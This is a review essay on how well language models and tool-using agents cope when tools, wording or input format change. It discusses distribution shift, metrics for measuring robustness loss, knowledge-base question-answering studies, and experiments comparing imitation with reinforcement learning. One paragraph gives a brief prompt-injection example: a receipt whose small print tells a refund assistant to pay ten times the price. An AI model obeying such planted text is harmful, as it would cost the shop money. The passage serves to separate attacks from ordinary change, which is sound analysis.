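# How well language models cope when their environment, language or input format changes

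## What it means for conditions to change, and how a loss is counted

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Developers train it on an enormous collection of writing, adjust it for conversation and particular kinds of work, and test it on tasks whose answers they know. Customers then use it under conditions the developers did not choose, with software that changes every few months, in languages nobody tested, and on photographs and phone calls as well as typed text. Machine learning researchers have long studied this general problem, which they call distribution shift. It now also concerns agents, which are language models that work in steps, calling tools such as a database search or a payment function and reading the results.

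Here, a distribution describes which inputs turn up, how often, and which correct answers go with them. In *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) define the absence of shift as the case where the joint probability P(X, Y) of an input X and its correct answer Y is the same in training and testing. Any difference is distribution shift. We can expect a low error rate on a large training sample to carry over to use only when both sets of data come from the same distribution.

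P(X, Y) is the product of P(X), how often each input occurs, and P(Y | X), how the answer depends on the input. Either can change while the other stays the same. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relationship between input and answer does not. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs that is later given cartoons. In concept shift, the correct answer for the same input changes. The chapter's example is that the usual name for a soft drink varies across the United States.

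This difference determines what we can fairly expect of a model. With the cartoons, what the classifier learned about cats is still true, so failing to apply it is a fault in the classifier. But if every cat counted as a dog from tomorrow and the pictures stayed the same, no program could detect the change from the pictures alone. Robustness tests therefore mostly change the inputs and keep the correct answer fixed.

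The distinction is somewhat less clear for agents, because an agent's input includes the documentation of its tools. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates a tool that is renamed but works as before from a tool that keeps its name while its documented behaviour changes. In the second case, the right action differs from the one the model learned, but the new description is in the model's input, so a model that carries on in the old way has made an avoidable mistake.

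### Three kinds of change

Suppose an online shop runs an assistant that handles refunds. A customer types, in English, that a kettle arrived broken. The assistant looks up the order, checks the date against the shop's rules and calls a tool named `issue_refund`. The developers built and tested the assistant on several hundred requests like this, and it did well.

Then the company that processes the shop's payments renames the tool `create_credit`. This is an environmental change, a change in what the agent acts on: its tools, the layout of a database, the procedures it must follow, the feedback it gets or its surroundings. The tool works as before, so only a model that had tied the action to the old name should have trouble. Another customer reports the same broken kettle in Thai. This is a linguistic change, a change in how someone words the request, and it includes paraphrases within English.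 Someone else sends a photograph of the receipt instead of typing the order number. This is a modality change, a change in the form of the input, and it includes switching from text to speech, tables or other structured data. In each case, the correct outcome is still to refund the price of one kettle to the person who paid it.

The division comes from *Distribution Shifts Are Bottlenecks* (Shu and Yu, 2023), which applied it to models that answer questions from a large store of structured facts. There, the structured records were the unfamiliar form, because language models train mostly on ordinary prose.

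A real request can change both the language and the input format at once. A customer in Bangkok who photographs a receipt will usually photograph a Thai one, and a low score on such requests could come from the language, the image or the two together. Separating these causes requires separate tests, one with Thai as text and one with English as a photograph. A change of language also tends to bring other differences with it. Thai receipts, for example, often give the year in the Buddhist calendar, which is 543 years ahead of the Western one, so a purchase made in 2026 is dated 2569.

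### How an agent carries an error forward

A classifier that misreads an input gets one answer wrong, but an agent that does so can fail the whole task, because it works in a loop where later steps build on earlier ones. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The harness, which is the software around the model, assembles a prompt from the standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model responds with either a final message or a request to call a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model produces a message for the user. The list of tools can change mid-conversation, since outside servers that supply tools may announce a new list at any time.

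Lv and colleagues describe the model as choosing each action based on a history h = (q, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …), where q is the request, each a is an action and each o is the observation it returns. Every entry stays in the history and influences every later choice. They call the resulting shifts "cascading".

In the Thai receipt example, the assistant gets the first step wrong and reasons correctly from there. It reads the year 2569, treats it as a misprint and settles on 2025. It then searches the 2025 orders, finds an earlier kettle that the same customer bought, works out that the refund period for that kettle has passed, and declines the request with an apology.

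If a task takes twenty steps and no error is ever repaired, an agent that succeeds at each step 99% of the time finishes about 82% of its tasks. At 97% per step it finishes about 54%, so a loss of two points per step becomes a loss of about 28 points per task. The assumption that no error is repaired is too pessimistic, because the loop also gives the agent chances to recover. For example, a call to `issue_refund` after the renaming returns an error message, and a competent agent will reread the tool list and try again.

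Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The original error occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the visible symptom appeared much later. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. This makes these failures hard to attribute to missing information. However, a language model annotated the runs, and the sample contains only failures, so it cannot show how often agents notice a mistake, correct it and succeed.

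A failed call leaves its text in the history even if it changes nothing in the outside world. In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) measured how that text affects an agent's success rate. They inserted failed actions and their error messages into the history of partly finished runs by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent does chores through text commands. The state of the household and the number of remaining actions stayed the same. One inserted failure lowered the success rate by 4.3 to 4.7 percentage points, and three lowered it by 8.2 to 8.8. Part of the drop came from the longer history, since harmless insertions of equal length also lowered the success rate. The failure content accounted for a further 1.9 to 3.8 points. Failed calls to a renamed tool may therefore continue to hurt a small model's performance even after it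 has found the new name. The experiment doesn't show how large the effect is in the strongest current models.

### Changed compared with what?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it later meets, and for large language models the training data is mostly unknown. The maker of a cat-and-dog classifier can check that the training photographs include no cartoons, but nobody outside the company can do the same for a commercial language model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on what they disclose, and the average had fallen to 40 out of 100, from 58 in 2024. Training data was among the most opaque topics, and no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported results on.

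European law has improved this only a little. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a continuing assessment of these documents, lists 80 summaries and 46 models for which the group could find none. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, which is typical of the large developers. According to the lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), most developers mention well-known collections such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without giving the version, and none named the specific websites it had crawled. An outside tester therefore cannot look up whether a given model's training data included ten thousand Thai refund requests.

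Some researchers avoid this problem by working only where the training data is known. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained a small model from scratch on synthetic stories that were expected to contain no spelling mistakes, then tested it on stories with typos, which were almost certainly new to it. *OODBench* (2026), a set of test images, used only models with documented training sets to check that its images lay outside the training data. Both solutions are sound, but they leave out the commercial models that most people use.

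A more common approach is to define the shift relative to fine-tuning, the part of the training that the tester controls. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task, and the tester knows all of those examples. Lv and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 6,050 examples of tool use and tested it on 880 others, keeping every kind of variation that appeared in the test out of the fine-tuning set. The model's original training may still have included similar variations.

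In-context learning leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The model works from instructions, documentation or a few worked examples that the user puts in the prompt. This is cheaper, but as Shu and Yu point out, the model has to reason over material in a form it wasn't specifically trained on. The two methods should be considered separately. Rogers and Luccioni (2024), in *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, observe that a model trained in a domain can reasonably be expected to outperform a comparable model that wasn't. So if a fine-tuned system outscores one that works from the prompt, the gap partly reflects the method and shouldn't all be counted as a loss caused by a shift.

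In-context learning has no fine-tuning set to compare against, so the tester has to name a reference condition, usually English text with the original tools. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends specifying both the reference and the shifted configuration, and always including a run without the shift in the same experimental setup. The paper is about systems that learn by trial and reward, but its advice also applies well here.

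This kind of comparison measures a difference in performance between two conditions, but it doesn't establish that the second was new to the model. If the refund assistant does worse in Thai than in English, Thai may have been scarce in its training, or the translation may have made the task harder. A result with no loss is also ambiguous, because the model may have seen the "new" condition in training. Rogers and Luccioni cite several studies that found common test sets inside training corpora. The choice of reference is also partly a convention, since a shop in Bangkok would treat Thai as the reference and English as the change.

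### Counting the loss

Once there is a reference condition, the basic measurement is simple. The clean score is the performance on the original tasks, and the changed score is the performance on the same tasks after one condition has altered. The loss in points is the clean score minus the changed score. The relative loss divides that difference by the clean score:

relative loss = (clean score − changed score) / clean score

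Suppose one refund assistant completes 90 of 100 requests with the original tools and 72 after the renaming. It loses 18 points, a relative loss of 18/90, or 20%. A weaker assistant drops from 40 to 26, losing 14 points, a relative loss of 14/40, or 35%. The weaker assistant has held up better in points but much worse in relative terms. The point loss is the number of additional customers per hundred who don't get their refund, while the relative loss is the share of previous successes that this drop represents. Relative loss becomes erratic when the clean score is low (a fall from 4 to 2 is a 50% loss, but a difference of only two requests), so it should always be reported with the clean score. Both figures are also net, and some requests may start to succeed while others start to fail, which only a finer measure would show.

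Robustness is the degree to which performance holds when conditions change but the task does not. It is distinct from capability, which is the level of performance itself. Kumar and Mishra (2025) point out in *Robustness in Large Language Models* that high accuracy alone does not establish reliability in use. Robustness alone does not make an assistant useful either. An assistant that completes 5 requests in 100 both before and after the renaming has lost nothing, but it completes too few to be useful to a shop. The stronger assistant in the example completes far more requests than the weaker one ever did, even with its tools renamed. Rogers and Luccioni suggest that for a working engineer "robust" means something like "sufficiently useful in practice", and by that standard the score after the change matters more than either measure of loss.

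Many authors, including Kumar and Mishra, count resistance to deliberate attack as part of robustness, but it is better to treat attacks separately from ordinary change. In *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) distinguish a natural difference between two distributions from a perturbation added to an input. In an attack, someone chooses that perturbation to cause a failure. A customer's blurred photograph of a receipt is an ordinary change, while a receipt with small print telling the assistant to refund ten times the price is an attack, and the attacker can keep trying new versions until one works. Average performance over the requests people really send is the useful measure for ordinary change, but it is a poor measure of safety against an attacker, who needs only one image to succeed.

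## Questions put to a knowledge base: the study that separated three kinds of change

In March 2024, at a student workshop of a European computational linguistics conference, Shu and Yu presented four tests of systems that answer questions by querying a large store of facts. They concluded that the language models of the time were too fragile for complex environments. Those models are now old. The largest one they fine-tuned has three billion parameters, and the only commercial model they prompted was GPT-3.5. The tests are still worth examining because newer studies use the same datasets and have the same measurement problems.

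### From a question to a query

A knowledge base stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (a designer, `automobiles_designed`, a car). Its schema is the vocabulary for these facts, made up of classes, such as designer or theatre, and relations, such as `automobiles_designed` or `capacity`. All four tests use Freebase, a public knowledge base that no longer receives updates. Most of the questions draw on a part of Freebase with 2,038 classes, 6,265 relations and more than 45 million entities, far too much to fit in a prompt.

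To answer a question, a system translates it into a logical form, a query that a computer can run on the knowledge base. One example in *Don't Generate, Discriminate* (2022), which describes a system named Pangu, asks which automotive designer designed the Aston Martin DB7 Zagato. With the names shortened, the query is:

`(AND designer (JOIN automobiles_designed DB7_Zagato))`

The inner part runs first. `JOIN` collects every entity that has the relation `automobiles_designed` to this car. `AND` then keeps those that belong to the class of designers, which gives the answer. To write this query, the system has to pick one car out of millions of entities and one relation out of thousands, and use their exact names in the knowledge base.

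Most studies score the answers with F1, which gives partial credit for a partly correct set:

F1 = 2 × correct entities returned / (entities returned + entities in the true answer)

If the true answer has four entities and the system returns three, two of them correct, it scores 4/7, or 0.57. The figures below are averages over all questions, multiplied by 100.

### Schema missing from the training questions

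The environmental test measures how well models answer questions that need a part of the schema the training questions did not use. It relies mainly on GrailQA, a dataset that Gu, Sadler and colleagues built for this purpose in *Beyond I.I.D.* (2020). A program generated logical forms from Freebase. Graduate students discarded those that no real person would ask about and wrote the remaining 4,969 as English questions, which 6,685 crowd workers then paraphrased. After swapping in different entities, the team had 64,331 questions.

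Gu and colleagues sorted the test questions into three levels by comparing the schema items in each question's logical form with those that occur anywhere in the training questions. At the familiar level, which they call i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), all of a question's schema items occur in the training questions, and the test questions are drawn at random from the same pool as the training questions. At the compositional level, all the schema items still occur in the training questions, but no training question has the same logical form. For example, the training questions may cover theatre capacities, producers and venues separately, while the test question asks which theatres with at least 10,000 seats have staged a show by a given producer. At the zero-shot level, at least one of the question's schema items is missing from the training questions. The zero-shot label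 depends only on GrailQA's training questions, not on anything else a model may have read, and is unrelated to the more common use of "zero-shot" for a prompt without examples.

The 2022 survey *Knowledge Base Question Answering* explains why this is hard. All the questions share one enormous knowledge base, so a system has to find the relevant part, and it easily overfits the parts it saw in training. Gu and colleagues give the example of a question about which home games the Oakland Raiders played, from a dataset with no American football in its training questions. A system that used simple word vectors chose a relation for a team's stadium, which it had seen in training. The same system with BERT, an early pretrained language model, found the correct new relation. On familiar questions, F1 was 51.6 with word vectors and 53.9 with BERT, so testing only those questions would not have revealed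 the gap on zero-shot questions, where the scores were 3.1 and 29.3.

Shu and Yu started from TIARA, a stronger system that retrieves candidate entities, schema items and logical forms, then has a fine-tuned language model write the final query. To make the test fair, they added a data augmentation method named GAIN. It samples logical forms and single facts from anywhere in Freebase and trains a small model on existing datasets to turn such samples into English questions. GAIN then uses that model to write a question for each new sample and trains the question-answering system on the results before the usual fine-tuning. The logical forms alone yielded 127,329 questions covering 12,942 relations, compared with 3,720 relations in GrailQA.

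With GAIN and the three-billion-parameter model, TIARA scored 91.2 on familiar questions, 80.0 on compositional ones and 77.8 on zero-shot ones. The zero-shot score is 15% lower than the familiar one, but the two scores come from different questions, so part of the gap may be due to difficulty. With model size held constant, GAIN raised the zero-shot score modestly, from 73.9 to 76.4.

GraphQuestions is a harder dataset, in which 98% of the test questions involve schema missing from the training set. GAIN raised F1 on it from 41.2 to 49.5, and the larger model reached 53.0.

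A smaller experiment suggests that GAIN makes the schema less new rather than making the model more robust. Shu and Yu had BERT pick the correct relation for each question in a dataset where half the questions involve relations absent from training. BERT's first choice was correct for 85.8% of the questions with seen relations and 81.5% of those with unseen ones. After GAIN, the figures were 87.8% and 89.1%, so the questions with "unseen" relations had become the easier half. GAIN's synthetic questions come from all over Freebase and can easily include those relations. Adding them is a good way to improve a product, but it reduces the shift and so tells us little about how the model would cope with schema that really was new.

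### One question in several wordings

The linguistic test uses sets of paraphrases. GraphQuestions, for example, has four ways of asking how many works a reviewer named Fresh Air has reviewed, all with the same logical form. Shu and Yu measured how much a system's F1 varies within each set. For n sets with m wordings each, where F1(i, j) is the score on wording j of set i and M(i) is the average for that set, their measure is:

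spread = (1/n) Σᵢ √[ (1/m) Σⱼ (F1(i, j) − M(i))² ]

This is the standard deviation within each set, averaged over the sets. They read a lower value as better adaptation to wording. Some invented scores for a single set of four wordings show a difficulty with that reading:

| Scores on the four wordings | Average | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
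| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A system that fails every wording has a spread of 0, the best possible score. Suppose a system answers all four wordings of one question correctly and none of another. Its average is 0.50 and its spread is 0. After more training, it still answers all four wordings of the first question and also answers two of the second. Its spread rises to 0.25, even though it gained two correct answers and lost none.

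One of the study's more surprising results is that GAIN raised F1 on GraphQuestions by 8.3 points but also raised the spread across paraphrases from 0.157 to 0.170. The larger model raised the spread further, to 0.200. Shu and Yu suggested that the extra training might have made the system more sensitive to particular phrases. That could be true, but the spread will also rise if a system that starts out failing most questions goes from answering no wordings of a question to answering some of them. To tell which happened, we would need to know how many wordings the system used to answer and now gets wrong, which the average spread doesn't show. On GrailQA, where the system already answered most questions, GAIN and the larger model raised F1 and lowered the spread (from 0.066 to 0.058), as we would expect if the spread largely follows the success rate. The GrailQA spread also reflects more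 than wording, because the dataset's paraphrase sets change the entities too.

Gu and colleagues had already used a method that handles this better. They computed an upper bound by counting a set as correct if the system answered at least one of its questions correctly, and a lower bound by counting it as correct only if the system answered all of them correctly. In the invented example, the upper bound rises from 50% to 100% while the lower bound stays at 50%, which shows that the system has improved but is not yet reliable on the second question.

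For later models, the best evidence on wording within English comes from other tasks. Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *FLUKE*, made small changes to existing test items, such as a misspelling, a switch from active to passive, a casual style or a rewrite in Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore. They produced about 100 altered items for each kind of change in each of six tasks. Theirs is a paired test, which compares each altered item with its own original. For tasks with a simple right or wrong answer, their score is the percentage of items on which the result flips:

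U = 100 × average of |m − o|

Here o is 1 if the model gets the original right and 0 if it doesn't, and m is the same for the altered version. Flips from wrong to right also count, on the grounds that the model is still depending on the wording. U therefore doesn't measure lost accuracy, and like the spread it is 0 for a model that gets everything wrong. It also includes any flips that would have happened if the same item were run twice unchanged.

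GPT-5's results flipped on an average of 1.6% of items in school mathematics and 8.8% in a test of following precise instructions. Negation caused the most flips in both, at 7% and 23%. Adding "not" to a problem often changes the correct answer, so these items test whether the model detects a changed task more than whether it copes with rewording. Without them, GPT-5's average flip rates fall to about 1.2% and 7.6%. Changes in capitalisation also affected results in the instruction test, where models treated capital letters in an instruction as instructions about capitalisation.

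Otmakhova and colleagues found that increasing model size helped only up to a point. In mathematics, the average for Meta's Llama 3.1 fell from 10.8% with 8 billion parameters to 4.2% with 70 billion, but was 5.5% with 405 billion. Models trained to reason at length before answering did better in mathematics, but one of them, DeepSeek R1, was the least stable of all eight at picking out names in text.

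### Questions from a search log

GrailQA's questions started as logical forms, whereas WebQSP's came from Google searches. A system that moves from GrailQA to WebQSP must therefore handle new schema and new wording at once, which Shu and Yu call the integrated aspect. They mainly compare the best F1 achieved without fine-tuning on WebQSP, 43.0, with the 79.6 that Pangu achieved after fine-tuning on it.

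The gap of almost 37 points reflects several differences between the systems. The score of 43.0 comes from the 2020 system by Gu and colleagues, which was given oracle entities, meaning that the testers told it which Freebase entity each question was about. Shu and Yu's own best system scored 34.5 with that help and 29.8 when it had to find the entities itself. Pangu used an automatic entity finder, so in this respect the comparison favors the untuned system. But Pangu is also a better system overall, so some of its lead doesn't come from being tuned on WebQSP.

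Gu and colleagues made the cleaner comparison, using one system with oracle entities throughout. The system scored 43 when trained only on GrailQA. Fine-tuning it on a tenth of the WebQSP training questions, roughly 300, raised the score to 65, and fine-tuning on all of them raised it to 70. A few hundred examples were therefore enough for 22 of the 27 points gained.

An improvement that quick suggests that much of the loss came from the dataset's conventions. Freebase often has more than one plausible relation for a question, and a system has to learn which one the annotators preferred. GrailQA's query notation also can't express every query in WebQSP. In *GRASP* (2025), Walter and Bast tested language models that explore a knowledge base through search tools, without fine-tuning. On 200 WebQSP questions, GPT-4.1 mini scored 46.1 with no examples, 57.4 with three random solved examples from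 the training set, and 71.0 with the three most similar ones. Three random examples can teach a model little beyond the dataset's conventions, so I would attribute the first 11 points to those conventions with some confidence. The similar examples may also contain the exact relation the model needs.

Other systems had the same problem. Khosla, Dutt and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Reasons for Non-generalizability of KBQA systems*, found that models that did well on GrailQA did significantly worse on other datasets without further training. The gap has since narrowed a great deal. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *GAPD*, gave four general-purpose models a harness for querying Freebase step by step and tested them on 200 WebQSP questions. Claude 4.6 Sonnet scored highest, at 76.7. Their own fine-tuned system scored 86.1 on the full test set.

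### Structured data in the prompt

Shu and Yu's "modal aspect" concerns structured data, not images or sound. They gave GPT-3.5, without fine-tuning it, a prompt with five solved questions similar to the new one. For all six questions, the prompt also listed candidate entities, classes, relations and logical forms that TIARA's retrievers had picked out of Freebase. GPT-3.5 then had to write the query for the new question.

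GPT-3.5 scored 71.4 on the GrailQA test set, about ten points below the fine-tuned system that used the same retrievers. On the separate validation set, it copied 79.62% of its outputs word for word from the prompt. The copied outputs had an average F1 of 86.19, compared with 30.29 for those it composed itself. Shu and Yu took this as a sign that GPT-3.5 could not use structured facts as well as it understood ordinary language.

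The numbers support a weaker conclusion. In the published sample prompt, the correct answer to the solved question is identical to the first candidate on the list, so copying was often correct. A new answer from GPT-3.5 was most needed when the retrievers had failed to supply a good candidate, which tends to happen on harder questions. The copied and composed outputs therefore come from different questions, and the 56-point gap between them doesn't measure the harm done by composing.

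The results differed by type of question. On questions with no counting or comparison, a version of TIARA that used only the retrieved logical forms scored 81.7 and GPT-3.5 scored 78.0, so GPT-3.5 sometimes gave a worse answer than a retrieved candidate would have. On superlatives, such as which item is the largest, the retrieved forms alone scored 8.3 and GPT-3.5 scored 52.3, so it could evidently build some queries that were not among the retrieved candidates.

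The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the input's form. That would require giving GPT-3.5 the same facts once as structured records and once as prose, but Shu and Yu compared it with other systems instead. GPT-3.5 may have struggled partly because it had only a small, fixed selection of Freebase to work with. Walter and Bast point out that a model without tools can't be expected to know a knowledge base's arbitrary identifiers and will usually invent them.

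Shu and Yu suggested tools and step-by-step planning as a remedy, and later results support this. In *SAGA*, Zhang and Tsuda (2026) tested gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on 1,000 GrailQA questions. It scored 11.5 when it wrote queries directly and 58.1 when it could look up entities, inspect their relations and run trial queries. The same change raised its WebQSP score from 11.4 to 40.1. The model was the same in both conditions, so the improvement came from its access to the knowledge base.

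### When unseen schema became the easier part

Every fine-tuned system that Shu and Yu listed did better on familiar schema than on unseen schema. Sun and colleagues report the same breakdown of GrailQA for newer systems, and for the four prompted models the order is reversed:

| System | Fine-tuned for the task | Familiar F1 | Compositional F1 | Zero-shot F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAPD | yes | 93.8 | 87.0 | 88.7 |
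| KBQA-R1 | yes | 91.5 | 82.5 | 85.2 |
| KnowCoder-A1 | yes | 81.1 | 70.6 | 84.1 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | no | 68.6 | 68.8 | 81.9 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | no | 70.1 | 65.7 | 78.0 |
| gpt-5.3-codex | no | 64.3 | 65.6 | 79.6 |
| GLM-5 | no | 62.1 | 64.4 | 75.5 |

GAPD, the paper's own system, is an eight-billion-parameter model that learned from the correct query steps as well as from whether its final answers were right. The prompted models answered only 200 GrailQA questions. The percentages for three of them are consistent with a split of 50 familiar, 35 compositional and 115 zero-shot questions. With 50 questions, the margin of error is more than ten points either way. The four models also answered the same questions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four separate experiments would be.

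One explanation for the lack of a drop is that the zero-shot level isn't a shift for a model that never trained on GrailQA. American football is no newer for such a model than any other part of Freebase. This fits the results of three older prompted systems in the same comparison, which score almost the same on both levels (51.5 and 52.1 for the best of them). It also fits the result for GPT-3.5 in the earlier study. Shu and Yu hadn't fine-tuned GPT-3.5, but its prompts contained solved GrailQA questions and its retrievers had trained on GrailQA. Its score fell from 85.3 on familiar questions to 67.2 on zero-shot ones.

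If that were the only reason, the newer models would score about the same on familiar and unseen schema, but they score 8 to 15 points higher on unseen schema. Chance may account for some of this. The zero-shot questions may also be easier, and there is decent evidence that they are. KnowCoder-A1 is fine-tuned and still does better on them. Sun and colleagues also used the validation set, whose zero-shot questions come from only five subject areas, compared with ten in the test set. Shu and Yu ran their best system on both sets. Its scores on familiar questions were about the same, 92.1 and 91.2, but its zero-shot score was 83.4 on the validation set and 77.8 on the test set.

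*Designing harder benchmarks for evaluating zero-shot generalizability in Question Answering* (2023) adds that GrailQA is skewed towards simple questions that need only one or two steps through the knowledge base. This affects the overall scores, since the F1 of Shu and Yu's best system fell from 87.2 on questions with one relation to 51.3 on questions with three. But the skew doesn't show that the zero-shot questions are simpler than the familiar ones.

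The two explanations are compatible, and I think both are probably needed. If the zero-shot questions are easier, GAPD's drop of 5 points from familiar to zero-shot understates what it loses when the schema is new. Testing one model with and without fine-tuning on the same questions would give a better estimate, by showing how much fine-tuning helps at each level. The table allows only a rough version of this comparison, because the models and samples differ. GAPD leads Claude 4.6 Sonnet by 25 points on familiar questions, 18 on compositional ones and 7 on zero-shot ones, so most of the advantage of fine-tuning disappears where the training questions no longer apply. On GraphQuestions, where almost all the schema is new, GAPD scored 55.1 and Kimi-K2.5 scored 53.3 on a sample of 100 questions.

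## Tools that change after training

Fine-tuning on knowledge-base questions helped least where the schema was new. Agents face a similar problem when someone renames a tool, rewrites its documentation or withdraws it after training. Lv and colleagues studied this in a setting they named OpenAgent. They trained one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in an unchanging simulated environment, then altered one thing at a time.

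### A closed world and two ways to train in it

The environment is a database of places in Beijing, with a name, phone number, district, coordinates and category for each. Random strings replace the real names and phone numbers, so the model has to use the tools instead of answering from memory. The model has twelve tools. `search_map_coordinates` turns a name into coordinates, `find_contact_at_coords` turns coordinates into a phone number, and `caller_id_lookup` turns a phone number into a name. Finding a location from a phone number takes two calls because no tool does it directly. Other tools return distances and discounted ticket prices. The longest questions need six calls.

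One copy of the model learned by imitation, which researchers call supervised fine-tuning. Training adjusted its parameters to make each action in a set of complete, correct runs more probable, given the history before that action. Every tool in these runs worked.

Another copy learned by reinforcement learning. Here the model makes several attempts at each question, and a program scores them:

reward = 0.8 × accuracy + 0.2 × format

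The training method, GRPO, scores each attempt against its group as (reward − group average) / group standard deviation. It then makes the actions in above-average attempts more probable and those in below-average attempts less probable. Failed calls returned a basic error code, so this model's training included some failures, unlike the imitation model's.

### What each model withstood

Lv and colleagues sort the changes into four tiers. Perception covers reading the request and the tool descriptions, and interaction covers responding to what the tools return. Reasoning covers new rules and a new order of steps. Internalization covers recognising an impossible task and applying a method in another field. The table gives the percentage of 880 test questions that each model answered correctly at the end of training. Where a change affects a single tool, the figures are for the adult ticket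 price tool.

| Condition | Untrained | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 29.3 | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Irrelevant text around the question | 14.0 | 75.2 | 61.0 |
| Tool renamed with synonyms | 30.0 | 78.5 | 87.7 |
| Tool given a random name | 21.6 | 66.8 | 79.2 |
| Familiar name, new meaning | 20.6 | 40.8 | 64.3 |
| Empty reply from the tool | 18.1 | 45.8 | 50.0 |
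| Reply naming a replacement tool | 23.2 | 48.9 | 88.5 |
| New discount rule | 28.0 | 68.9 | 92.3 |
| Order of tools reversed | 20.2 | 39.7 | 43.6 |
| Medical tasks | 26.8 | 59.2 | 87.8 |

Only some of the questions need the price tool, so the loss on those questions is larger than the overall figures suggest.

Renaming `get_adult_cost_by_name` to `fetch_grownup_price_using_name` did little harm to either the model trained with reinforcement learning or the one trained by imitation. When the name was changed to `get_1_adult_cost_by_name`, the reinforcement learning model still scored 90.9%, but the imitation model fell to 66.9%. A near-copy of the old name may be harder for the imitation model than a completely new one, because the model can easily complete it as the old name. With a random name such as `Tool_r6t7`, a model has only the description to tell it what the tool does.

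In the hardest naming test, the price tool kept its name, but its description limited it to service fees, and a new tool gave the ticket price. The untrained model called the original tool, which was now forbidden, at a rate of 1.6%. That rate was 4.8% after reinforcement learning and 23.4% after imitation.

Lv and colleagues call this dependence on names symbolic anchoring. In the demonstrations, each tool name always had the same use, so a model could reproduce them perfectly without reading the descriptions. They argue that reinforcement learning forces a model to read the descriptions because a mistaken call lowers its reward. But the names also stayed fixed during reinforcement learning, so a model could have received full reward by memorising them. A simpler explanation is that reinforcement learning changed the original model less. The untrained model already avoided the forbidden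 tool, and imitation training used a learning rate 30 times higher. But learning rates aren't directly comparable between the two methods, so this doesn't settle the question.

In *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, Laskar, Fu and TN (2026) give another reason to doubt that imitation is inherently this brittle. They compared the full fine-tuning that Lv and colleagues used with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of added ones. On a four-billion-parameter model, LoRA scored higher on all three datasets, while full fine-tuning left the model worse than before training on two of them. They also tested models of six sizes on datasets other than the one each had trained on. Reinforcement learning did best in 29 of 54 comparisons, but its average lead over imitation with LoRA was less than one point. The datasets differed in ordinary ways, with no deliberately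 misleading names, so the gap could be larger under harsher changes.

The two models differed more in how they handled replies from tools. In one test, the distance tool returned an error stating that it now required `mode=3`. The reinforcement learning model repeated the call with the new value. The imitation model invented an explanation of what mode 3 meant and looked up an unrelated phone number. Lv and colleagues suggest that imitation on clean runs teaches a model to continue with its plan regardless of what the tools return. Reinforcement learning helped much less when the tool returned nothing, even though a working alternative was available.

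Only the imitation model had trouble when the discount rule changed. The price tool returns a discounted price, and the user asks for the original. The adult discount factor was 0.5 in training, and the description changed it to 0.1 in the test. Given a discounted price of 18.8, the imitation model wrote out the correct division by 0.1 but gave the result as 94, followed by the right answer, 188, in brackets.

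Unfamiliar wording hurt reinforcement learning more than imitation. When Lv and colleagues buried the question in a long, friendly message, reinforcement learning lost 33% of its original score, compared with 9% for imitation, and ended up with the lower score. Shorter rewrites in a casual or indirect style also hurt it more. Its advantage therefore applies to changes in the tools and their replies, not to every kind of change.

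Lv and colleagues also report that robustness falls as training continues. Their detailed results support this for reinforcement learning on the price tool with a new meaning, where the relative loss grew from 18% at step 40 to 30% at step 280. The score still rose from 44.2% to 64.3%, so stopping early would have produced a worse agent. For imitation, the relative loss on the same test shrank between steps 200 and 800.

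### Reversing the order of the tools

The three main tools find coordinates from a name, a phone number from coordinates, and a name from a phone number. Lv and colleagues reversed all three, so a name led directly to a phone number, and finding coordinates from a name took two calls instead of one. They changed the tool names and descriptions to match, so the prompt contained all the information needed for a new plan.

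Both trained models lost about 52% of their clean score, while the untrained model lost 31%. In the recorded runs, the trained models often acted as if the old connections still existed. The tools were connected in the same circle in every training question, so a memorised sequence always worked and the models never had to work out a route through unfamiliar tools. Reinforcement learning rewarded the memorised sequence as reliably as imitation did. The medical test was much easier for the reinforcement learning model because that test kept the order of steps and only replaced each tool with a medical counterpart, such as one that finds a clinic's coordinates.

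The exact size of the loss is less certain. The model trained by imitation scored 13.4% on the reversed tools after 400 steps and 15.1% after 600, both below the untrained model, then 39.7% after 800. Its scores on the original tasks showed no similar jump. Because the reversed-tool score varies so much between checkpoints, the training runs need to be repeated before anyone relies on its precise value.

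### Answering when there is no answer

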